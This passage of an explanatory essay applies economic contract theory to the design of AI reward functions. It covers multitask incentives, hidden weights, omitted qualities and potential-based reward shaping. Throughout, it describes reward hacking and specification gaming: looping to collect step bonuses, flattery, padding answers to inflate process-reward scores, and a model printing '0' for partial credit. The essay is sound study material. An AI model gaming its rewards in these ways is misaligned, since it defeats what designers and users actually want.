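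The outcome and local measures in the three-action example are not balanced, because display moves the local measure and nothing else. Suppose the principal adds a third measure that registers only display, $(0,0,1)$. The set is now balanced, and

$$f = g_1 + 0.5\,g_2 - g_3$$

With bonuses of 1, 0.5 and −1, the agent does 1 unit of solving, 1 of checking and no display. Display still raises the local score, but the deduction cancels the resulting reward.

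If only the outcome measure were in use, adding the display measure would not help. The display measure is informative about what the agent does, but an agent who gains nothing from display already does none, so the best bonus for it is zero and the share stays at 90 percent. Once the local measure is in use, the display measure adds 8.3 percentage points. As Budde notes, a measure's contribution can depend on which others the principal can use.

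His result fails if a court cannot verify even one of the measures in a minimal, balanced scorecard, because no formal contract could then achieve the ideal. He thinks this is likely for measures based on customer or employee surveys, which lack the legal standards that govern financial accounts. His defense of pay formulas therefore applies only to scorecards where every relevant form of gaming shows up in at least one measure and every measure can affect pay. Kaplan and Norton's worry remains reasonable for any other scorecard.

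### When the principal gets the weights wrong

The proof that another measure never hurts assumes the principal can give it little or no weight. Suppose the principal gives the outcome and local measures equal weight, perhaps because it seems fair or because nobody knows a better weighting. The combined measure is $(1,\,1.5,\,2)$, so display now earns more per unit than anything else. Even with the best equal bonus, about 0.34 for each measure, the contract achieves 43 percent of the ideal surplus, less than half of what the outcome measure achieved alone.

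Even that figure holds only if the principal notices the problem and weakens the bonuses. A principal who kept the old outcome bonus of 1.2 and added a local bonus of 1.2 would get a surplus of −2.2, which is worse than not hiring the agent.

The principal can also go wrong by overlooking display. A principal who believes that the local measure is $(0,1,0)$, responding only to checking, will calculate bonuses of 1 and 0.5 and expect the ideal result. The agent instead does 1 unit of each action, and the share is 50 percent.

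| Contract | Outcome bonus | Local bonus | Solving | Checking | Display | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measure only | 1.20 | none | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 90% |
| Both, best weights | 1.17 | 0.08 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 91.7% |
| Both, principal overlooks display | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Both, equal weights at best strength | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 43% |

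The principal who overlooks display gets exactly as much solving and checking as intended, and the outcome measure is exactly as predicted. The loss is the extra pay needed to compensate the agent for display and keep the agent in the job. The only sign of the problem is the local score, which is 3 instead of the expected 1, and a principal who trusts the score might mistake this for good news.

How much weight the local measure can bear depends on how easily the agent can fake it. Suppose its response to a unit of display varies while its response to checking stays at 1:

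| Response to a unit of display | Best local bonus | Share with best weights | Share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 94.4% | 74% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 91.7% | 43% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 90.5% | 16% |

When the agent can't fake the local measure, even carelessly chosen weights improve on the outcome measure's 90 percent. As faking gets easier, the possible gain shrinks toward zero and the possible loss grows. In the original example, where the response is 2, the local measure helps only if its bonus is less than 15 percent of the outcome bonus. A new measure helps when its weight reflects how easily the agent can fake it. It can do harm when it rewards a worthless action, such as display, that was always possible but earned nothing under the outcome measure.

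These gradual trade-offs depend on the agent's costs. If all effort comes from one pool and the agent cares only about the total, the agent chooses whichever action pays best. When the local bonus is below half the outcome bonus, the agent chooses solving, and the local measure changes nothing. When it is above half, the agent chooses display, and the client gets nothing of value. Adding the local measure can only do harm here, because an outcome bonus of 1 is already ideal for this agent: solving is as valuable as checking and earns full credit.

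### Paying more for what is badly measured

Chaigneau and Sahuguet argue in *Misaligned Agents* that when a strong bonus on a well-measured goal draws effort away from a badly measured one, raising the bonus on the neglected goal to restore the balance makes gaming and misallocation worse. In their model, a manager divides a fixed budget between two goals, such as profit and the environment. Before deciding, the manager sees how much good a dollar would do for each goal and how far it would move each measure. For the badly measured goal, the two are only weakly related, so a strong bonus on it leads the manager to spend when the measure is easy to move, whether or not the money does any good.

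In a numerical case of the model, a bonus for the environmental measure helps at a low rate and hurts at a high one. The profit measure is perfect, while the environmental measure rises with spending on average but fluctuates independently of the real benefit. All shocks have a standard deviation of 1, manager and firm prefer the same starting division of the budget, and departing from it costs each of them equally (both cost parameters are 1). The best contract pays for the environmental measure at half the rate for profit, which offsets the average pull toward profit and yields a gain of 0.167 over a fixed salary. With equal rates, the gain falls to 0.125 even at the best overall strength, the same as with no environmental bonus. With twice the rate for the environment, it falls to 0.042.

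In the model, then, a badly measured goal should still earn a weak bonus, well short of what would restore the balance. Chaigneau and Sahuguet's preferred remedy, a manager who personally cares about the neglected goal, lets the firm reduce that bonus further. In the same numerical case, hiring the best such manager lowers the environmental rate from 0.167 to 0.125 and raises the profit rate from 0.333 to 0.375.

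### Paying on the total over time

A principal can also split pay too finely in time. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) study an agent who works over many periods while the principal observes what happens in each. Pay could depend on the whole history, including winning streaks and late recoveries, but they prove that the best contract needs only a count for each kind of event. If there are $N$ kinds, such as small sales, large sales and returns, pay is a linear function of the $N$ totals, and $N$ doesn't grow with the number of periods.

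In the simplest version, which Holmström describes in his lecture, the agent sells one unit or nothing in each period and can adjust effort after seeing all earlier results. The best contract pays a base amount plus the same bonus for every sale, and the agent responds with the same effort throughout. This result assumes that the agent has exponential utility, so past earnings don't change the agent's attitude to risk, and that effort has a cost in money. Every period then presents the same problem, so the principal has no reason to vary the bonus. A varying bonus would also encourage gaming, as when a salesperson with a monthly target delays sales until the next month.

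The theorem answered a puzzle that James Mirrlees raised in the 1970s. In his model, the agent chooses effort once, and luck follows a normal distribution. The principal can then get as close as desired to the ideal by paying a fixed wage with a severe penalty for extremely bad results. Such results are very unlikely unless the agent has shirked, so a hard-working agent bears almost no risk. But an agent who watches results come in can slack off once they are good enough to rule out the penalty. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute their result partly to this wider set of options, which lets agents exploit complicated, nonlinear pay rules.

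This is an argument against making pay depend on timing, not against using many measures. The best contract can still have $N$ different prices, and setting them is the same weighting problem as before. Paying at each sale instead of at the end also does no harm as long as the rate never changes, because a constant bonus per sale adds up to the same amount as a commission on the total.

### Hiding the weights

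An agent who knows the weights can concentrate on whatever earns the most reward for the effort. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when the benefits of this kind of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks.

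In the model, a principal wants balanced effort on two tasks. The agent finds one task easier, by a factor $\lambda$, but the principal doesn't know which. If the contract pays both tasks at the same known rate, the agent works only on the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would correct this if the principal knew which it was. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help, because a contract generous enough to make one type of agent willing to do the task it finds harder is even more attractive to the other type, who finds that task easier. The paper proves that no menu of linear contracts with known weights can get both types to work on both tasks.

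The alternative is to toss a coin after the agent has done the work. One task then earns the full rate $\beta$ and the other earns $k\beta$, where $k$ is less than 1. An agent who dislikes risk and has worked on only one task faces a gamble, and can reduce the risk by doing some of both. When the agent does work on both tasks, the gap between effort on the easier task, $e_{\text{easy}}$, and on the harder one, $e_{\text{hard}}$, satisfies

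$$r\beta(1-k)(e_{\text{easy}} - e_{\text{hard}}) = \ln\frac{\lambda - k}{1 - k\lambda}$$

where $r$ is again the agent's risk aversion. Suppose the harder task costs 20 percent more effort per unit, $\beta$ is 1 and the losing task earns nothing. With a risk aversion of 1, the agent does 0.31 units of the easier task and 0.12 of the harder one. With a risk aversion of 4, the figures are 0.23 and 0.19. A risk-neutral agent would ignore the coin and do only the easier task.

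The coin toss exposes the agent to extra risk, which the principal must pay the agent to bear. Ederer and colleagues show that a contract with known weights is better if the principal knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the principal cares too little about balance. They also consider only contracts in which pay is linear once the coin has landed. A complicated enough nonlinear contract could do better than the coin toss, but it would be hard to describe and understand. In an extension to many tasks, the principal rewards a randomly chosen subset, and rewarding fewer tasks has the same kind of effect as lowering $k$.

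Hiding the weights would not have solved the problem of display. In this model, each measure tracks one useful task, so an agent who balances the scores also balances the useful work. But if display is the easiest way to raise a score, an agent who wants to hedge against the coin toss has a reason to do more of it.

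## How far the economic models apply to AI reward functions

The contract models describe people who work for pay, whereas an AI system's reward is a number that the training method uses to adjust it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that writing contracts and designing reward functions still share a structure. An ideal contract would set the agent's pay for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts leave gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting is costly, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons: designers overlook cases, engineering is costly, and nobody knows how to train a system on some of what designers want.

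A single task often includes several goals. A robot sent for coffee must also avoid hurting the people in the break room. Designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward the car for helping traffic flow. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore carry over Holmström and Milgrom's advice and suggest rewarding speed less than the measurements would allow, and sometimes leaving an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

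They also point out that a gap can do more harm in a reward function than in a contract. Suppose a contract pays a mover for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The mover walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because law, custom and reputation fill the gap. A robot with the same reward has no reason to avoid the vase. A language model may have absorbed some of these norms from human writing, but the reward does nothing to preserve them.

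### What happens to qualities the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a world with several attributes that a person values, where the reward covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point, raising one attribute means lowering another. The paper proves that if optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and earn more reward.

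In their example, a system recommends online content, and its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, total value rises with each attribute added to an equally weighted reward: 10 for one, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and the ideal, 20, for all four.

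The result is very different when an omitted attribute can fall a long way. Suppose each attribute at level $s$ is worth $1 - e^{-s}$, and the levels can't add up to more than zero. If every level starts at zero, shifting 3 units from diversity to ad revenue gains 0.95 in value from ad revenue and loses 19.1 from diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under conditions like these, any fixed reward that omits even one attribute eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds even when the reward covers nine attributes out of ten.

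Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies that don't require a broader reward. One is to make the system hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any increase in reward is a real gain. The other is to revise the reward as the system works. With both remedies in place, rewarding two attributes at a time is enough to reach the best outcome. At each stage, the designer picks the attributes on which a unit of resources currently does the most and the least good, and the system shifts resources from the latter to the former. This works only if the system leaves all other attributes unchanged, which they acknowledge is hard to arrange.

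### A model of partly evaluated work

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmström and Milgrom's model more directly. A piece of work has $N$ qualities, and the evaluation covers $K$ of them. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, and effort $e_i$ on quality $i$ produces $g_i(e_i)$ of it, with diminishing returns. A unit of quality $i$ is worth $w_i$ to the designer. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing $\sum_i \tilde{w}_i\,g_i(e_i)$, with these effective weights:

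$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward per unit of quality $i$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the model's behavior follows the reward rather than aims it has already absorbed from the designer. Those aims correspond to a teacher's willingness to teach thinking skills without a bonus.

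The main proof uses the ratio $D_i = \tilde{w}_i/w_i$, which Wang and Huang call the *distortion index*. It equals $1-\lambda$ for every unevaluated quality and is higher for every evaluated one. At the agent's optimum, one more unit of effort adds the same amount to its objective whichever quality it goes to. If an unevaluated quality got its ideal share of effort or more, every evaluated quality would have to get more than its ideal share, because evaluated qualities have higher ratios. Total effort would then exceed the budget, so unevaluated qualities must get less than their ideal share.

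Suppose there are three equally valuable qualities ($w_i = 1$), production is $2\sqrt{e}$, the budget is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The agent then divides its effort among them in proportion to $\tilde{w}_i^2$.

| Reward weights | Effective weights | Effort | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.46 (ideal) |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 3.27 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 3.33 |
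| 1, 4, 0 | 1, 2.5, 0.5 | 0.13, 0.83, 0.03 | 2.92 |

Adding a reward for the second quality helps if its weight is right but does harm if the weight is four times too high. The added reward breaks even at a weight of 1.6 and works best at 0.67. The best weight is below the quality's true value because part of the extra effort is diverted from the third quality, which is unrewarded. As in the projection result for several measures, the outcome depends on the direction of the weights. The share of the ideal value achieved is the cosine of the angle between the effective weights and the true ones.

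Wang and Huang propose calculating $D_i$ before deployment to predict gaming. A designer could compute $r_i$ from the reward model and ask experts for $w_i$. Wang and Huang predict flattery if the reward favors pleasing answers over accurate ones by more than the designer would. The index ranks the qualities in this example, but they also state that an evaluated quality gets too much effort when $D_i$ is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. The table contradicts this, because the first quality has an index of 1 in every row, yet its effort ranges from 0.13 to 0.67 against an ideal of 0.33. Whether a quality gets too much effort also depends on the other weights.

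With no reward at all, the model's effective weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the agent achieves the ideal. Total effort is fixed and the absorbed aims are already in the right proportions, so a reward can only disturb them. The model therefore can't explain why anyone would use a reward. Its numbers also depend heavily on $\lambda$. If the agent followed only the reward ($\lambda = 1$), value would be 2.00 with one quality rewarded and 2.83 with two. Weighting the second quality four times too high would reduce value to 2.43, which is still better than leaving that quality out. A badly weighted extra signal does the most harm to an agent that would otherwise have behaved well.

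### Why tools reduce coverage

Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation falls behind as an agent gains tools. Each tool adds at least one quality, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Pairs of tools add more, such as whether the output of one suits the other. If $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that interact, $T$ tools give at least

$$N(T) = T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

qualities. If every pair interacts, 5 tools give 15 qualities and 50 tools give 1,275. A team that can afford to evaluate two qualities per tool covers 10 of the 15 but only 100 of the 1,275. Coverage approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

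The proof that gaming gets worse without limit assumes that the loss grows as coverage falls, but the earlier result shows only that some loss exists whenever coverage is incomplete. In the same example, with one rewarded quality and $\lambda$ at 0.5, the loss falls from 5.7 percent of the ideal with 3 qualities to 0.5 percent with 100, because the one reward has less and less influence on the total. With $\lambda$ at 1, the loss does grow, from 42 percent to 90 percent. The conclusion is plausible for an agent that cares about little except its reward, but the model doesn't prove it in general.

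### Whether one score controls only one quality

The tools argument assumes that each quality needs its own evaluation. One objection is that a single check of the final result can reflect many qualities at once, since a program may fail if any one of its tools is misused. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so $K$ is 1 however sophisticated the grader. If they were right, an outcome reward would almost always leave more room for gaming than a set of local rewards.

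This doesn't hold in their own model. The agent in it maximizes a weighted sum, which is a single number however many qualities go into it. If a grader reads the whole answer and gives one score that rises equally with each of the three qualities, the effective weights are 1, 1 and 1. The agent then reaches the ideal 3.46, not the 3.27 it would reach if the score counted as covering one quality. A list of twenty criteria that all respond to the first quality does no better than one criterion. If a single score weighs the qualities as the designer does, the many changes to the work that leave the score unchanged also leave the value unchanged.

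A rubric reward also reaches the model as a single number. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares the usual weighted sum of criterion scores with a single overall score from a grader that sees all the criteria. With either method, the room for gaming depends on which qualities change the score and by how much.

The written weights may not reveal those rates. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria can move the total by unequal amounts, even when the grader correctly separates met from unmet criteria. Suppose a rubric weights accuracy and clarity equally, but the grader scores accuracy 0.9 when met and 0.1 when unmet, and scores clarity 0.6 when met and 0.4 when unmet. Meeting the accuracy criterion then raises the total four times as much as meeting the clarity criterion.

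Adding scores together also lets high scores on easy criteria make up for low scores on hard ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. Under the rubric for the sorting program in the first section, a program that crashes on empty input can still earn half the reward for readable names and comments. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) notes a related limit, that some solutions are not the best under any linear weighting. Suppose a model has three options, which score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two qualities. No positive weights make the balanced option best. A designer who wants balance could still use a single reward number by setting it to the lower of the two scores.

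The reply is better supported as a claim about learning. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compares a grader that judges two answers on one criterion with a grader that gives a single overall verdict on all $K$ criteria. When the criteria have equal weights, the overall verdict carries about $1/K^2$ as much information about any one criterion, or a hundredth when there are ten. A model trained on the overall verdict may therefore take longer to learn which part of its answer was at fault.

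Separate scores preserve more information than a single total only if the training method keeps them separate. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that when GRPO adds the rewards before comparing attempts, its update depends only on the weighted total. *GDPO* (2026) instead rescales each reward within the group of attempts, then adds the results. Suppose two attempts compete for two one-point rewards and the weaker one earns neither. GRPO gives the stronger attempt the same credit, 0.71, whether it earned one reward or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

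Rescaling also changes the weights, so a designer who chose equal weights would in effect be training on unequal ones. For example, dividing each criterion's score by its standard deviation makes a criterion that 1 attempt in 20 meets count about 2.3 times as much as one that half of attempts meet.

### What carries over

*Substitution* applies to AI reward functions wherever qualities compete for a limited resource, such as response length or tool calls. It is weaker where the same work improves several qualities, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

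*Neglect of omitted qualities* likewise carries over only if something competes with the omitted quality. Otherwise, the reward gives no reason to change it.

*The harm from bad weights* applies most directly to AI reward functions, because it requires only that training push the model toward a higher total reward, whether that total comes from one grader or twenty.

Weakening incentives also has a counterpart in AI training. Many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward as the model drifts from its starting behavior. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the reward as a contract and this penalty as something like the agent's cost of effort. In one experiment, they used a reward model to steer a language model's choice of words without retraining it. Strengthening the reward raised the average reward, but GPT-4 rated the steered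 answers worse than the unsteered ones more than 60 percent of the time. A tight cap on the reward for each token prevented this.

Their theory also shows that the best reward can differ from a response's true value to the user. Suppose a model gives a slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Using those values as the reward raises the share of neutral answers only to 23 percent, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69 percent. When the reward must stay between zero and some maximum, the best scheme gives the maximum to every response above a cutoff and nothing to the rest. This result favors a coarse reward over a graded one only because the theory assumes the designer can measure what the user wants.

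### What does not carry over

Some writers doubt that incentive theory applies to AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that performance pay can't readily motivate a system with no interest in money, and that such systems often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) agrees that incentive pay "has no purchase" and recommends monitoring and built-in constraints. These are good objections to paying a finished agent, but a training reward changes what the system does whether or not the system already wants the reward. The objections therefore undermine the parts of the theory about persuading someone to work, but not the parts about which work a weighted total of rewards encourages.

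*Risk premiums*, the extra pay that cautious workers need for uncertain income, are among the parts of the economic models that do not apply. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, so noise that averages out needs no compensation, although it can slow learning. This removes one of the economists' main reasons for adding signals, which was to take luck out of pay. It also weakens the case for hiding the weights on those signals, since a system that maximizes expected reward responds only to each weight's average value.

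*Participation* doesn't apply either, because nobody has to pay a model enough to keep it in the job. The 50 percent figure for the principal who overlooked display therefore doesn't apply to a model, because that principal's whole loss was compensation for wasted effort. Display still wastes computation and readers' time, and under a fixed budget it displaces useful work.

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll 2015) drops the assumption that the designer knows all the agent's options, which is a convenient simplification even for human work. The principal in its model knows only some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by the worst outcome the unknown ones could lead to. The best guarantee comes from paying the agent a fixed share of output. Suppose the share is a third and a known action would give the agent an expected 400 after costs. The agent will only prefer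 another action if its expected pay is at least 400, so expected output must be at least 1,200, which leaves the principal at least 800. The guarantee fails if pay depends on a proxy, because an unknown action might earn the agent 400 and produce nothing. AI training searches a huge range of outputs, so designers have to expect such actions. They can't calculate safe weights for a local reward if they don't know the easiest way to fake it.

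The remaining difference is that the contract models list the agent's possible actions in advance, with fixed costs, and assume that the agent finds the best one. Training changes what an AI model can do, and it starts from what the model already tends to do. An action that would earn a high reward has no effect on training until the model tries it. The contract models can therefore help estimate the room for gaming, but they can't predict which behavior a training run will reach, such as the small model's habit of printing "0" for partial credit.

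## What adding step-by-step rewards does to the best policy

In the contract models, a task is one round of effort followed by one payment. A system that acts over many steps can also collect the same reward repeatedly.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, three steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which is one complete attempt. The designer worries that the robot will rarely reach the goal by chance, so she adds a reward of 1 for every step toward it, with no penalty for steps away. Walking straight to the goal earns 3 + 10 = 13, but moving back and forth for 100 steps earns 50.

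A robot that keeps track of time can earn even more. If the episode lasts at most 100 steps, it can pace for 96 steps, collect 48, and then walk to the goal for a total of 61. It still finishes the task, but at step 99 instead of step 3. Without a time limit, a robot that never arrives earns the most. Shrinking the bonus to 0.1 only means the robot has to pace for longer. 100 steps of pacing now earn 5, less than the 10.3 for going straight to the goal, but 300 steps earn 15. Trained systems have learned loops like this, including a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that skipped its race to collect bonuses.

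### Paying for changes in a score

The loop pays because the robot keeps the reward for a step nearer when it undoes that step. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general remedy. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every situation $s$. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

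Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so a reward that arrives $k$ steps later counts $\gamma^k$ times as much. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1.

Consider an attempt that passes through situations $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the potential is zero where the attempt ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the robot's actions can't affect where it starts. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In an endless task with $\gamma$ below 1 and a bounded potential, the end term shrinks to zero without requiring a zero potential at the end.

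In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, with $\gamma = 1$. Each step toward the goal then earns 1, and each step away earns $-1$. The potential is also zero when an attempt runs out of time.

| Behavior | Goal reward only | Bonus for steps nearer | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Pace for 100 steps | 0 | 50 | 3 |
| Pace for 96 steps, then walk to the goal | 10 | 61 | 13 |

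Shaping adds 3 to every row, so pacing gains nothing. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, slides on the 1999 paper, points out that the cancellation works for any policy, not just the best one. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

Roitman calls the result "loop immunity" and states that a loop changes the potential by exactly zero. This is true of the potential, but with discounting the shaping rewards around a loop needn't sum to zero. At $\gamma = 0.9$, one step nearer and one step back earn 1.2 − 0.63 = 0.57. The loop also delays all later shaping rewards by two steps, which makes them worth 0.57 less and cancels the gain.

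Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, only changes of the potential form preserve the best policy in every environment. A designer who knows little about the environment can therefore rely only on that form. Other changes may still be safe in a particular environment. If each step in the corridor carried a penalty of 1, the original bonus of 1 would be harmless, because a round trip would lose 1. Klassen's version has the same step penalty but a bonus of 3, so each round trip gains 1 and the loop returns. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterizing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

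### Why end states need a potential of zero

The requirement about end states is easy to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the starting potential is zero and nothing is discounted, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, so the best policy now goes to the end state whose original reward is 0. The formula for each step is correct, but the episode ends with no later step that subtracts the 1,000.

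Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step. He shows that this moves the problem back one step, because the total then depends on the potential of the situation just before the end. The fix is to keep the final shaping reward and set the end potential to zero. This applies to time limits too, since they can end an attempt in any situation.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomicRL*, use the insufficient rule to train robot arms on long chores. Their potential is roughly the share of subtasks completed, and they give no shaping reward on the final step, even after a timeout. Suppose a chore has five subtasks, finishing it earns a reward of 1, and the shaping has a weight of 1. A policy that always stalls after four subtasks keeps a shaping reward of 0.8 as partial credit. A policy that finishes the chore 40 percent of the time and otherwise achieves nothing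 earns slightly less, even though the first policy never finishes. However, Zhang and colleagues reduce the shaping weight during training, partly because they expect lasting extra rewards to draw the robot toward local gains. If the weight falls to zero, the final stage of training uses the outcome reward alone.

### Flaws that shaping preserves

Potential-based shaping, when applied correctly, neither creates new ways to game the reward at the optimum nor removes existing ones, because it adds the same constant to the total reward of every policy, honest or dishonest.

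Suppose a faulty switch lies two steps behind the robot, and stepping on it ends the episode and gives a reward of 11 but has no value to the designer. With the outcome reward alone, reaching the switch earns 11 and reaching the goal earns 10. With shaping, the totals are 14 and 13. The best policy goes to the switch in both cases, so the room for gaming is the same.

Shaping can still affect whether the robot finds the goal or the switch first. A robot that wanders at random has a 60 percent chance of reaching the switch first, because the switch is closer. With shaping, the robot gains 1 for its first step toward the goal and loses 1 for its first step toward the switch. A robot that favors actions that have earned reward so far will probably reach the goal first, and if it then explores little, it may never find the switch. A potential that rose toward the switch would lead the robot there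 sooner.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how the effect on learning can coexist with an unchanged optimum. In Q-learning, a classic training method, the learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error

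$$\delta = r + F(s,s') + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the original reward. Now take a learner that gets no shaping reward but starts with every estimate higher by $\Phi(s)$. Its error is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

which equals $\delta$. Given the same experience, the two learners make the same corrections forever. The added $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a situation, so it doesn't affect the choice between them under the usual rules for choosing actions. Shaping therefore works like an initial guess about which situations are promising, which experience gradually corrects.

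A bad guess can make learning much slower. Wiewiora notes that when estimates start too low, the number of steps a learner needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In environments without randomness, it grows at most polynomially if estimates start too high. Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a 25-by-25 grid where the potential equals the true value of each square. The best action then has a long-run shaped value of zero, and every other action has a negative one. A learner whose estimates start just below zero recognizes the best action the first time it tries it, while one whose estimates start well above zero has to try the alternatives too. The theorem implies nothing about speed, although Roitman lists convergence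 5 to 50 times faster among the guarantees of shaping.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for Wiewiora's equivalence unrealistically strict, because the two learners must see the same sequence of samples. It also cites proofs that certain forms of shaping speed up learners that build a model of their environment.

Language models usually learn without a table of estimates, but potential-based shaping has a similar role in their training. With $\gamma = 1$ and a zero end potential, the rewards from step $t$ onward add up to the outcome reward minus $\Phi(s_t)$. The model's next choice can't change $\Phi(s_t)$, so subtracting it leaves the average update the same and can make individual updates less noisy. If the training method instead gives every token credit for the total reward, as GRPO commonly does, the shaping subtracts the same number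 from every attempt at a prompt. Comparing each attempt with the group average cancels that number, so the shaping has no effect.

### Whether process reward models inherit the guarantee

Roitman has some basis for invoking potential-based shaping, because a process reward model assigns a number to the text written so far, and that number can serve as a potential. Whether the guarantee of potential-based shaping applies depends on how those numbers are used in the reward.

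Suppose a grader scores a solution after each of its four steps, giving 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If the reward is the sum of these scores, the steps total 2.8. The model can add another 9 by restating its last line ten times, since each restatement also scores 0.9. A correct answer adds only 1. The model is rewarded repeatedly for the same progress, though this isn't literally a loop because the text never returns to an earlier state. Yang and colleagues report that summing step scores is a main cause of gaming with these graders. Some designers use the minimum score instead.

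Now suppose the grader gives the bare prompt 0.4 and the model is rewarded only for changes in the score. The four steps earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and a restatement earns nothing. This stops the padding but isn't yet enough for the guarantee. The changes add up to the grader's score for the finished solution minus its score for the prompt, so the reward still depends on the finished solution's score. If the changes have a weight of 2, a persuasive wrong solution that scores 0.9 earns 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.0, while a terse correct one that scores 0.2 earns 1 + 2 × (0.2 − 0.4) = 0.6. The designer also has to set the potential of the finished solution to zero, so that the last step cancels whatever the model gained by raising the grader's score. The two solutions then earn −0.8 and 0.2, and their difference is again exactly the value of a correct answer.

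The guarantee can hold even if the grader changes during training. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a result by Devlin and Kudenko that extends it to potentials that vary over time. The added rewards still cancel only if a situation has the same potential when the model enters it and when it leaves. If the grader can give the same partial solution different scores on different readings, the designer can meet this condition by scoring each partial solution once and storing the result.

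*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the guarantee for a controller that steers a frozen language model, with the end potential set to zero. Its experiments use a potential of zero everywhere and reward only the quality of the finished task. Other systems reward steps in ways the theorem doesn't cover. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) gives Text2Reward and Eureka as examples. Both use a language model to supply general dense rewards, so bad output from that model can change the best policy. *PiCA* (2026) adds step rewards to a search agent's outcome reward and subtracts a penalty from turn 3 onward to discourage gaming. The penalty may stop an agent from searching endlessly for reward, but it also changes the best policy, since a long search now earns less than a short one that reaches the same answer.

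The proof also assumes that training counts later rewards. It doesn't cover methods that train each step on approval alone and ignore what follows.

### When one reward can stand in for another

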